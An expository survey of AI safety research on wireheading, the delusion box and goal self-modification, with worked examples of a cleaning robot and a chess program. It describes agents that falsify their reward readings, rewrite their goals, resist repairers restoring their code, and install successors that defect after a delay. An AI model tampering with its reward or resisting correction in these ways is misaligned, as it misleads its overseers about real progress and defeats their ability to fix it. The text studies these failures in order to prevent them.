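# Wireheading and self-modification as two ways an agent escapes an objective it cannot meet

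## Objectives, reward signals and the two escapes

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a chess program, a robot, an animal or a person. Many agents do badly by their own objective, sometimes because they have no way to do well. Such an agent can try to improve its circumstances, or it can escape the objective in two ways. It can corrupt the signal it uses to judge how well it is doing, which researchers call wireheading. It can also change what it values so that its present circumstances count as good, which they call self-modification of goals.

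Wireheading and self-modification look alike from outside because both give an agent an excellent score without improving the world. But they act on different parts of the agent, so an engineer who prevents one may not prevent the other.

### The parts of an agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates many of the accident risks it discusses with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose that robot works instead in a private house that nobody could keep clean. Three large dogs live there, the windows do not close, and builders next door raise dust all day. Even when the robot works as hard as it can, about a fifth of the floor is clean at any given moment.

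For this robot, the world is the actual state of the house. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) suggests that for a robot vacuum cleaner this could be the position of the dirt and of the objects in the way. The robot can't observe this state directly. Its sensors, such as a camera and a dust detector, give it a partial picture (a camera in the hall doesn't show the kitchen). The reward function is a program that takes in the sensor readings and outputs a number between 0 and 1, here the clean share of the floor. This number, which is 0.2 on most days, is the reward signal, the robot's measure of how well it is doing.

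One of the two remaining parts is the policy, the rule that picks the next action given everything the robot has done and observed so far. The other is the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events and so determines what the robot is trying to achieve.

The utility function and the reward function are easy to confuse because both attach numbers to good and bad outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, they are nearly the same. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reinforcement learning as the special case in which an agent's utility at each step equals the last reward it received. A robot with that utility function tries to get high reward readings. But a designer could instead define utility by the state of the floor, and then the robot would use the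 reading only as evidence of that state. As long as the reading is accurate, nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them.

The reward reading can be wrong, however. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper models this with a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed reward in each situation. The function returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged in the rest of the house.

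The same paper proves that, without some further assumption, even a clever robot cannot tell that the shower reading is bogus. For any combination of true reward and corruption, there is another in which the true reward is inverted, so that good situations become bad and bad ones good, and the corruption is adjusted so that the robot sees exactly the same readings. Over t steps, the true rewards that a given policy collects in the two cases add up to t, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst policy. A robot that leaves the shower and bakes cakes has no guarantee either, since for all it can tell the cake reading is the corrupt one. To do better, the robot needs knowledge from outside the signal, such as a set of situations in which its designers have made sure that the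 reading is right.

### Four things to do about a low score

The robot in the dusty house has four broad options.

| What the robot does | What it changes | The floor of this house | The score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans better | The world | A little cleaner | A little above 0.2 |
| Leaves for a cleaner house | Which part of the world it deals with | As dirty as before, or dirtier | Whatever the new house allows |
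| Falsifies the reading | The sensors or the reward signal | Dirty | 1, according to the signal |
| Stops caring about dirt | The utility function | Dirty | 1, according to the new utility function |

Leaving is a legitimate solution if the objective applies to whatever house the robot is in, but it is neglect if the objective applies to this particular house.

The last two rows are the escapes. In Amodei and colleagues' versions of the falsified reading, the robot might switch off its vision, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new ones. In each version the robot's values are unchanged, but the reading no longer reflects the state of the floor. In the bottom row the camera works and the robot registers every dog hair, but its values have changed so that dog hair no longer counts against anything.

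The two escapes need different repairs. Fixing the blinded robot's camera brings the low score back at once, but if a robot has rewritten its utility function, someone would have to restore the old one. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-modification and "observation modification" as different lines of work, with different papers under each. The reward function is the program that turns sensor data into the reward signal, and authors disagree about which escape an agent makes when it rewrites that program.

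Some bad behaviour belongs in neither row. If the designers reward the robot for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes in order to clean them. If they judge it by how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. In both cases the sensors, the signal and the robot's values work as designed, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. Such tricks are usually called reward hacking, a term that also covers wireheading.

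"Wireheading" comes from science fiction, mainly Larry Niven's stories of the late 1960s and 1970s, in which addicts run a current through a wire into the brain's pleasure centre, much as laboratory rats had done in experiments. The word had reached writing on AI safety by the time Yudkowsky (2001) used it in a section heading of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Authors now use it in several senses, some broader than others. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to agents that relieve their needs without doing their task, while *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) applies it only to rewriting the reward function's source code.

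### What an escape is worth

Here, an agent is "unhappy" when its expected score is far below the highest possible score. A robot with an expected score of 0.2 out of 1 is unhappy in this sense even if it has no subjective experience.

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives a rival definition that also leaves out conscious experience but measures results against the agent's expectations. An agent is happy at a given step if the reward it gets plus its new estimate of future rewards is higher than its old estimate. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. So once the robot has learned how hopeless its house is, it expects 0.2, gets 0.2, and is no longer unhappy by their measure. That is a sensible way to model disappointment, but the temptation to escape depends on the gap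 between 0.2 and 1, which the robot doesn't close by lowering its expectations.

How large is the temptation? Let the robot's score at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let v be the score it expects per step if it carries on as it is. Agents usually give less weight to the distant future, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much less: each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With γ = 0.9 the present step counts in full, the next one 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and a step ten steps away about 0.35. If the robot scored 1 forever, its discounted total would be

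1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1−γ),

which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If it scores v forever, the total is v/(1−γ). An escape that yields 1 forever therefore adds

(1−v)/(1−γ).

The robot in the dusty house, with v = 0.2, gains 8 by escaping, while an identical robot in a tidy flat, with v = 0.9, gains 1. Now suppose escaping carries a penalty of 2, because it takes effort or risks getting caught. The robot in the dusty house still gains 6 by escaping, but the robot in the tidy flat would lose 1, so it keeps cleaning. Without the penalty, both robots escape.

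The formula gives only limited support to the idea that designers can prevent escape by keeping an agent's score high. An agent escapes whenever v is below 1 − c(1−γ), which is 0.8 for the numbers above. If the robots give more weight to future reward, with γ = 0.99, the gains rise to 80 and 10. With c = 2, both robots now escape, and an agent would need a score of at least 0.98 to stay. A high score protects against escape when c is large and the agent is fairly short-sighted, but when c is small and the agent has a long horizon, almost any shortfall is enough to make it escape.

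The escape can also beat legitimate remedies. Suppose the unhappy robot could move, at no cost, to a house where it would score 0.7. Moving would add 0.5/(1−γ), or 5 at the original discount factor, while the escape adds 6 after its cost. The escape adds more because it gives the maximum score, which real houses seldom do. Afterwards v is 1, so the robot has nothing to gain from cleaning or anything else. Amodei and colleagues observe more generally that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop.

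The sum also assumes that an escape can yield at most 1. Without a cap, the difference between happy and unhappy agents disappears. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of learning agents, a simulated agent can step on a tile that lets it replace all its later rewards with the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10^16. Compared with that reward, it makes no difference whether the agent was scoring 0.2 or 0.9. Capping the reward restores the difference but doesn't remove the incentive to escape, because a robot can still get a reward of 1, which is within the normal range, by shutting its eyes. The simulated agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* learned from a provably capped signal and still wireheaded.

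### Whose score counts

This arithmetic applies only if the agent, when choosing what to do, counts the score it would have after the escape, which is the 1 in the formula.

Suppose the robot stops cleaning after either escape, and the clean share of the floor falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Measured by that share, the escape is worth (0.05 − 0.2)/(1−γ), which is −1.5 at γ = 0.9, so it is a loss even if it takes no effort. The same escape is worth 8 or −1.5, depending on which score is summed.

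Whether an agent has a reason to wirehead depends on what its objective is about. A robot that seeks high readings values a false 1 as much as a true one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the pure case, an agent whose utility function is the reward it reads, even when that reading is a delusion. Such an agent gets the most utility possible from any state in which something holds the reading at 1. A robot whose utility function is about the floor can predict that painting over its camera lens would remove no dirt, so it has no reason to do it.

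Whether an agent would choose to modify itself depends on which values it uses to judge the result. Under later-utility evaluation, the agent judges a possible future by the values it would have by then. A future in which the robot does not mind dirt then scores 1 at every step, and the change is worth 8. Under current-utility evaluation, the agent judges the same future by the values it has now. It foresees a filthy house and a robot that does nothing about it, and the change is worth −1.5. Amodei and colleagues compare this second attitude to that of someone who would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they were taking it, but does not want to become an addict.

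Tomasik (2014) suspects that many agents will avoid wireheading, either because they are too dumb to know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would serve their current values badly. He calls the argument speculative, and it doesn't cover agents between these extremes, which can count the later score without calculating anything. A simple learner that enters the shower by accident, receives a 1 and becomes more likely to go back has in effect added the 1 to its sum, without planning to or knowing what a reward sensor is.

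So knowing that an agent is unhappy is not enough to predict whether it will escape. One also has to find out which of the two scores steers that particular agent's behaviour, whether the agent is a learning program, a rat with an electrode in its brain or a patient adjusting to an illness.

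## The delusion box, a device that falsifies what an agent observes

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four imaginary agents a "delusion box", through which an agent can feed itself any input it likes, whereas the robot in the shower comes across its false reading by luck. They asked which agents would use the box. Three of the four do, though only one seeks reward, so an agent doesn't have to want reward to use it.

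### The model

At each step, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent's sensors. The box runs a program that turns each observation from the inner environment into the one the agent receives. At first the program changes nothing. Every action has two components, a move in the inner environment and a new program for the box, so the agent can replace what it sees at any step. The inner environment has no access to the program, and at this stage nothing can alter the agent itself.

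The agents are modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner. Such an agent starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, drops those that its observations contradict, and picks the action with the highest expected utility over the rest. No real computer could run one, but its reasoning is ideal by definition, so if it uses the box, bad reasoning isn't the cause.

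The four agents differ only in what they value and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The last reward received, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicted its latest observation correctly | The next m steps, equally |
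| Knowledge-seeking | Higher, the less probable its whole history was beforehand | Only the step that lies m steps ahead |

### A robot chooses between work and the box

The reward-seeker's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with a 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. But it isn't certain that it has a box. Let p be the probability it assigns to having one, and let r be the average reward it would earn without using the box if it has one.

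If the agent tries the box, it expects at least p, since it gets 1 if the box exists and can't get less than 0 if it doesn't. If it works honestly, it expects at most p·r + (1−p)·1. The last term is generous, because it assumes that in a world without a box honest work would earn full marks. Even so, the box wins once

p > 1/(2 − r).

The robot in the dusty house has r = 0.2. If it thinks a box exists with probability p = 0.6, using the box is worth at least 0.6 and honest work is worth at most 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.52, so it uses the box. For the robot in the tidy flat, with r = 0.9 and the same p, honest work could be worth as much as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94, so these bounds don't determine which option it chooses. They guarantee that a robot uses the box only when p exceeds about 0.56 in the dusty house or 0.91 in the tidy flat. If the robot in the dusty house more realistically expected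 0.2 from honest work whether or not a box exists, it would use the box as soon as p passed 0.2.

So an agent with a low honest reward needs weaker evidence before it tries the box. A high honest reward offers little protection, since Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make p as high as the argument needs. The threshold is below 1 for any agent whose honest reward is below 1, and using the box carries no penalty in this model. A later proposal, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), addresses the exploration. A sufficiently pessimistic agent, which values a plan by the worst world model it takes seriously, expects little gain from testing whether wireheading works.

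### The other three agents

The goal-seeker's goal refers only to its observations. Suppose it wants to see a spotless kitchen. Cleaning the kitchen would take six steps, while the box can display a spotless one in a single step with probability p. If each step of delay halves the value, cleaning is worth 1/64 and the box is worth at least p/2, so the goal-seeker prefers the box when p exceeds 1/32, or about 3 percent. It does so only because cleaning takes longer, and it would gain nothing from the box if it could reach its goal just as quickly by working.

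The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because a constant signal is easier to predict than the world. It makes fewer mistakes in learning that it has a box than it would in learning exactly which environment lies behind it. Once it believes that it more likely than not has a box, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence and makes no further errors.

Both of these agents have to replace the observation itself, so they can no longer observe the world, while the reward-seeker falsifies only one number, its reward, and can still observe everything else.

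The knowledge-seeking agent's goal is to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Since it wrote the box's program, the program's output gives it no information about the inner environment. That output is consistent with every environment that contains a box, so the agent has to observe the inner environment without the box to tell them apart. Ring and Orseau conclude that the best knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use" the box, which leaves room for occasional use. They call their results statements and arguments, not theorems and proofs.

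As Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, this result depends on the box being unable to produce real randomness, because an agent that values improbable observations could otherwise get them from noise. Something similar happened in *AIXIjs*, where simulated agents explored a grid with one tile that gave rewards at random. Two knowledge-seekers that valued improbable observations found the tile and stayed on it, after exploring about 66 percent of the grid on average. A third valued only changes in its own beliefs. Once it had learned how the tile worked, the noise no longer changed those beliefs, so it moved on and covered about 77 percent of the grid, though results varied widely between runs.

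Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. Its objective keeps it from falsifying its inputs, but few designers would want to give an agent that objective. A robot designed to learn everything about dust, for example, has no particular reason to remove it.

### When the environment can damage the agent

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. In the second stage of the model, the agent's code sits inside the inner environment, which can read it and overwrite it. (The agent can also submit new code for itself, which leads towards the other escape.)

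Ring and Orseau compare the agents with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 at every step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. For the reward-seeker, they consider a simple case where the agent's code can only be replaced by a "simpleton", a program that always makes the same move and sets the box to output 0. The box delivers a reward of 1 while the original code runs and 0 once the simpleton takes over. This matches the survival agent's utility, so the best reward-seeker behaves just like the best survival agent.

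The escaped robot has no reason to clean, but this gives it a reason to stop anyone from interfering with its code, including a repairer who comes to restore the accurate reading. Ring and Orseau mention that the goal-seeker could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to reach a safe state before turning to the box. The prediction-seeker has a harder time because it must observe the world to stay safe, and each observation brings prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it, since an intact agent can still run out of surprises.

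### Hibbard's reply: score the model of the world

The utility of the first three agents depends on what comes through their sensors. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model built from observations, and a film of happy dogs would not improve that judgement.

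In mathematical form, the agent considers each state z that the world might be in, given its history h, and weights the utility of that state by its probability:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(z).

A robot that thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the floor is 10 percent clean and a 0.3 probability that it is 50 percent clean has a utility of 0.22. If it tapes a picture of a clean floor over its lens, its model includes the tape, so the picture is no evidence about the floor and the probabilities don't change.

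The box therefore brings no gain, and Hibbard shows with an example that it can bring a loss. Three switches change in a regular pattern, with a 1 percent chance of error at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it names the position of the third. A delusion box lets it set the two visible readings itself. If it leaves the box alone, it can infer the third switch correctly 99 percent of the time. If it uses the box, it has to guess and is right half the time. A second example, where the agent must predict a switch that it does see, gives 0.875 without the box and 0.5 with it.

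Using the delusion box hurts the agent only because it deprives the agent of information. In a deterministic world that the agent had already modelled perfectly, it would have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard acknowledges this but argues that the real universe is random enough to make observation permanently useful.

The reply depends heavily on the agent's model. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function has to identify the right thing in a model that doesn't exist yet. In the example with the switches, the instruction refers to "the variable the agent can't observe", which works only if there is exactly one. An instruction such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. The model must also be right about causes. A robot whose model wrongly includes tape as a cleaning product will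 tape over its lens to clean. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts the dependence on accuracy but thinks that bad models cause simpler disasters first, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head.

Defining utility over states of the world does not by itself stop an agent from choosing delusion, because the sensors are part of the world too. The pure reward-seeker in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* has such a utility function and would still choose delusion. To prevent this, the utility function must depend only on the parts of the world outside the sensors.

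### Can the agent edit its beliefs?

If utility depends on the model, the robot could raise its utility by corrupting the model, for example by overwriting its internal map so that every room counts as clean.

Whether an agent benefits from altering its own model of the world depends on which model is used to evaluate the change, just as the appeal of new goals depends on which values are used to judge them. Hibbard's equations use the model the agent has learned so far to evaluate every possible future, including those in which the agent believes something else. An agent built this way has no more reason to falsify its model than to falsify its observations.

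Using the present model is also a problem because early models are poor and designers want the agent to replace them. Hibbard notes that an agent might try to block such updates, since they would make things worse according to its current, approximate utility function. Learning can also cause trouble without any tampering. If retraining makes the model store the chance that a room is dirty where it used to store the chance that the room is clean, a utility function that reads that location in the model will reward the wrong thing.

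Avoiding the delusion box also depends on the current model scoring the *world* in each simulated future, rather than the agent's observations of it. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) examines an agent that simulates futures and scores them with its present reward function. This agent gains nothing by changing the reward function or the reward signal. But the function takes observations as its input, so a future full of fake pictures of clean rooms still gets a high score, and the delusion box remains attractive.

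*Superintelligence and wireheading*, an online forum post, considers an agent divided into modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict results, assign values and make the final choice. If the choosing module became very good at predicting the value module's ratings, it might start choosing actions to get high ratings later, including actions that rewire the value module. This could happen even though the agent as a whole had a utility function about the world. A commenter replies that someone would have to have trained the choosing module on the ratings of future decisions, whereas the natural design trains it only to make the present decision well. That seems right for agents that people build module by module, but it is less reassuring about a system that acquires its internal organisation through training, where nobody specifies what each part optimises.

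Hibbard's analogy for his proposal blurs the distinction between wireheading and self-modification. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. That is a reason against changing one's goals, but the delusion box would leave his values unchanged and feed him false reports that his wife was well.

### Reward as evidence

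Hibbard's agent needs someone to write down its utility function, which is hard for a goal like making people happy. Rewards are easier to give, since a person only has to react to what the agent does. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent meant to learn from rewards without having an incentive to wirehead. The agent aims to maximise a true utility function that it doesn't know, and it treats each reward as evidence about that function.

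The paper's example is a chess program with a judge. The judge looks at the state of the world and issues a true reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Between the judge and the program stands a *self-delusion function*, d, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

observed reward = d(true reward).

It has the same role as the corruption function in the shower example. If the program fixes its sensor at 1, d returns 1 whatever the judge decides.

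Treating reward as evidence is not enough to remove the incentive to tamper with the sensor. Suppose the program can either keep the game level or lose it. It assigns a probability of two-thirds to the judge scoring a loss as −1, and one-third to the judge wanting it to lose and scoring a loss as 1. A level game is worth 0 in both cases. If the program loses on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1, it will see a loss followed by a reward of 1 and conclude that the judge wanted it to lose. It uses that conclusion to value the plan at 1, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove the general result that, without a further constraint, an agent that learns its utility function from reward assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward-seeker does.

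The constraint they add compares two predictions for each state: how likely the program is to *see* each reward, and how likely each reward is to be the state's *true* value, given what the program now believes about the judge. An action is permissible only if the two predictions agree in every state it might lead to. With the sensor rigged, the program is certain to see a 1 after losing, but it believes a loss has only a one-third chance of being worth 1. The predictions disagree, so the action is not permissible. Losing without rigging the sensor is permissible, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than a level game.

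The program can still learn. The rule only prevents it from choosing an action because it knows in advance which way the evidence will point. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Your belief about whether there is milk should change when you see it, not when you decide to open the door. It would be cheating to tape a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

A small simulation had 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward-seeker always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent picked only from permissible actions, and under most settings these all led to states with an accurate sensor.

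For the constraint to work, the two predictions must agree whenever the sensor reading is genuine. Otherwise, the rule would also forbid actions that don't falsify the reading. Designers can arrange this by giving the agent a few states in which they guarantee the reading, and two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation. The robot in the shower lacked this kind of outside knowledge. The agent must also have at least one permissible action, and its designers must be able to query its probabilities. Its list of candidate utility functions should exclude, or give very little weight to, any that value the reading itself, because those fit every observation, genuine or fake. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences open.

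The rule removes the incentive to tamper, but tampering can still go undetected. When the game is level, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because a working sensor would also read 0. The rule also protects only the channel between the judge and the program. It doesn't stop a program from threatening the judge, or making the judge easier to please, so that the judge itself gives a high reward. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) proposes assigning a value of 0 to any action after which people rate the same events more highly than before. He doubts that anyone could prove this will always work and suggests estimating the probability that it will instead.

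The delusion box changes what an agent observes but leaves its goals intact. A program that deliberately loses a game and decides that losing was the point looks much like one whose goals have changed. But it still wants to do what the judge values, and is mistaken about what that is because its sensor is rigged. Among the other agents that use the box, the reward-seeker still wants reward and the goal-seeker still wants to see its kitchen clean.

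## The chess program that can rewrite its own goal

An agent that can edit its own code can change its goal, so it doesn't need a delusion box. In a 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program submits moves as strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's utility at each step is that reward, and the designer expects it to use its intelligence to find good moves.

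But a bug in the interface lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". From then on, every situation has the highest possible utility. Whether the program types the command depends on how it values the future.

The example has no figures, so we assume some. Each step is one game, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The program faces a strong opponent and wins 30 percent of its games. After the rewrite, its goal no longer favors good moves over bad ones, and it wins only the 5 percent of games in which the opponent blunders badly. The discount factor γ is 0.9, as in the dusty house.

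### Each action also picks the next goal

In most models of agents, actions affect only the environment. Everitt and colleagues turn each action into a pair:

action = (move, utility function for the next step).

If the program's current utility function is u₁, the action (Knight F3, u₁) moves the knight and leaves the program unchanged. The action (Knight F3, "return 1") makes the same move but also replaces the utility function, so the program chooses its next move according to a different goal.

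In a variant of the model, each action picks the next policy directly. Self-modification then includes both a robot plugging itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a program that plays differently after a thousand games may still be following a single rule that maps everything it has seen so far to its next move.

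The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers. The agent can make any modification at any step and knows which modification each action makes. If this agent reliably leaves its goal alone, an agent with fewer opportunities to change its goal will too.

The model also assumes that modifications matter only through the behaviour they lead to. The environment doesn't react to them, and the agent's utility function neither rewards nor punishes them. A designer could write a utility function that punishes all self-modification, but it would also punish useful changes, such as one that lets the program find the same moves in less time. It may be hard to write a penalty that spares exactly those changes.

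### Three ways to value the rewrite

Let h₁ stand for everything that has happened by the end of step 1, h₂ for everything by the end of step 2, and so on. At step 1 the agent has the utility function u₁, and its action determines u₂. Each of the three agents in the paper picks the action with the highest expected total utility, but they calculate that total differently.

The *hedonistic* agent uses later-utility evaluation. It scores each step with the utility function it will have by then:

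E_same[ u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + … ].

The *ignorant* agent scores every step with its present utility function:

E_same[ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ].

The *realistic* agent does the same, but it predicts the future differently:

E_real[ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ].

E_same is the average over futures in which the agent's current policy keeps choosing the moves, even if the agent modifies itself. E_real is the average over futures in which the moves come from whatever policy the agent has installed by then. So the realistic agent evaluates futures with its current utility function and anticipates how modifying itself will change its later moves, while the ignorant agent doesn't anticipate that change.

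Counting from the first game after the command, the chess program's options look like this.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of "return 1" | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.3/(1−0.9) = 3 | 1/(1−0.9) = 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.05/(1−0.9) = 0.5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each row.

A hedonistic agent can do no better than to choose "return 1" at every step (Theorem 14). Every utility term is then 1, so the discounted total is 1/(1−γ), which no policy can beat because utility never exceeds 1. The total doesn't depend on u₁, so the result holds whatever the agent's original goal was. It also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later play. A chess program of this kind can predict that it will soon play terribly, but it will still choose "return 1" because a lost game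 will also score 1.

The program's behavior after the rewrite is less clear. If it remains hedonistic, it has a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function, since its expected total would drop from 10 to 3. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive. If it instead judges the future by "return 1" alone, a future in which someone repairs it or switches it off also scores 1, so it has no reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues mention both possibilities but leave the exact conditions open.

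Theorem 15 compares two policies that make the same moves but install different successors. An ignorant agent gives them the same value because it expects its present policy to choose all later moves in either case. The chess program therefore assigns both options a value of 3, and the tie-breaking in its code determines whether it types the command. If it does, it will win 5 percent of its games instead of the 30 percent it expected. An ignorant Mars rover would likewise not count a collision that damaged only its computer as a loss. Agents are typically ignorant when their designers assume that actions can affect only the outside world.

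Theorem 16 shows that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs is also optimal, as judged by u₁, in every situation the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor that would play badly after one particular reply from the opponent. The original policy would do at least as well after every reply, and strictly better after that one. The agent gives each reply a probability above zero, so the successor has a strictly lower expected value, and the agent won't install it because it maximises expected value. The policy it does install is therefore optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

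Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since these agents maximise the quantity the paper uses to measure performance. The theorem also shows that the goal doesn't erode over a series of rewrites. The agent may still modify itself, for example by installing faster code, but only in ways that are no worse by the standard of u₁.

Hibbard had proved a weaker version in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He asked whether an agent whose utility function keeps it away from the delusion box might rewrite that function and then use the box. His proof that it won't assumes that the agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. But under this assumption an ignorant agent won't modify itself either, because it always expects the same value whether or not it does. Theorem 16 drops the assumption, and without it only the realistic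 agent is safe.

A realistic agent with a win rate of v loses (v − 0.05)/(1−γ) by typing the command. That is 8.5 for a program that wins 90 percent of its games and 2.5 for one that wins 30 percent. But a program that wins 5 percent however hard it tries loses nothing, and Theorem 16 doesn't rule the rewrite out. A realistic agent with no influence over its score could therefore give up its goal, though it would have no reason to. Even a slight chance that its moves will matter one day is enough to make keeping the old goal the better choice.

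### The older argument

The idea that agents protect their goals is older than these theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification and their utility-measuring systems from corruption. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

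In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. A malicious arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, it would work against its original goal from then on, so agreeing is about the worst thing it could do by its present values. The same objection applies to smaller changes. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

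Everitt and colleagues conclude that this argument works only for agents that foresee the effects of modifying themselves and judge those effects by their current utility function. High intelligence doesn't guarantee the second condition. The hedonistic agent of Theorem 14 replaces its goal with an easy one even if it plans perfectly. They warn that this matters in practice because many AI systems are based on reinforcement learning, and an agent built to optimise its utility at each step as it comes has an incentive to self-modify.

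Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because by the time it fails to take suitable means to the goal, it no longer has that goal.

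A forum thread with the same title, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, includes the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. According to Southan, she has failed by "the goal" but never by "her goal". A critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first day she still wants a blue wall and knows that there won't be one unless she presses the button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she fails to take a necessary means to an end she has at that moment.

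Marian's critic seems right about any agent whose goal is that the wall should *be* blue, no matter who wants that by then. But Southan says in the thread that the paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, only that doing so would not be instrumentally irrational. The theorems are compatible with that, since they assume current-utility evaluation as part of how an agent works, and nobody derives it from rationality. A chess program that adds up the realistic total will refuse "return 1", whether or not accepting would be irrational.

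### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, which no real program does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available total by up to a small amount ε.

Suppose this agent installs a successor that goes wrong at step t and loses an expected δ from then on. Because of discounting, the loss counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ when the agent makes its choice at step 1. The agent's margin of error lets it overlook anything up to ε, so the later loss can be as large as

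δ = ε/γ^(t−1),

until it reaches 1/(1−γ), the whole of the attainable total. If ε is 0, the loss is 0 at every step, which gives a much shorter proof of Theorem 16.

For the chess program, suppose ε is 0.1, which is 1 percent of the maximum total of 10. A loss of 10 that begins at step 45 counts for about 0.097 at step 1, which is less than ε. A program that comes within 1 percent of the maximum could therefore install a successor that plays properly for 44 games and then types "return 1".

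Mistaken values or beliefs don't have this effect if the agent optimises perfectly. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1−0.9) = 0.2 from any point onward, however long it has been running. The agent never installs a successor that it judges worse by its own nearly correct values.

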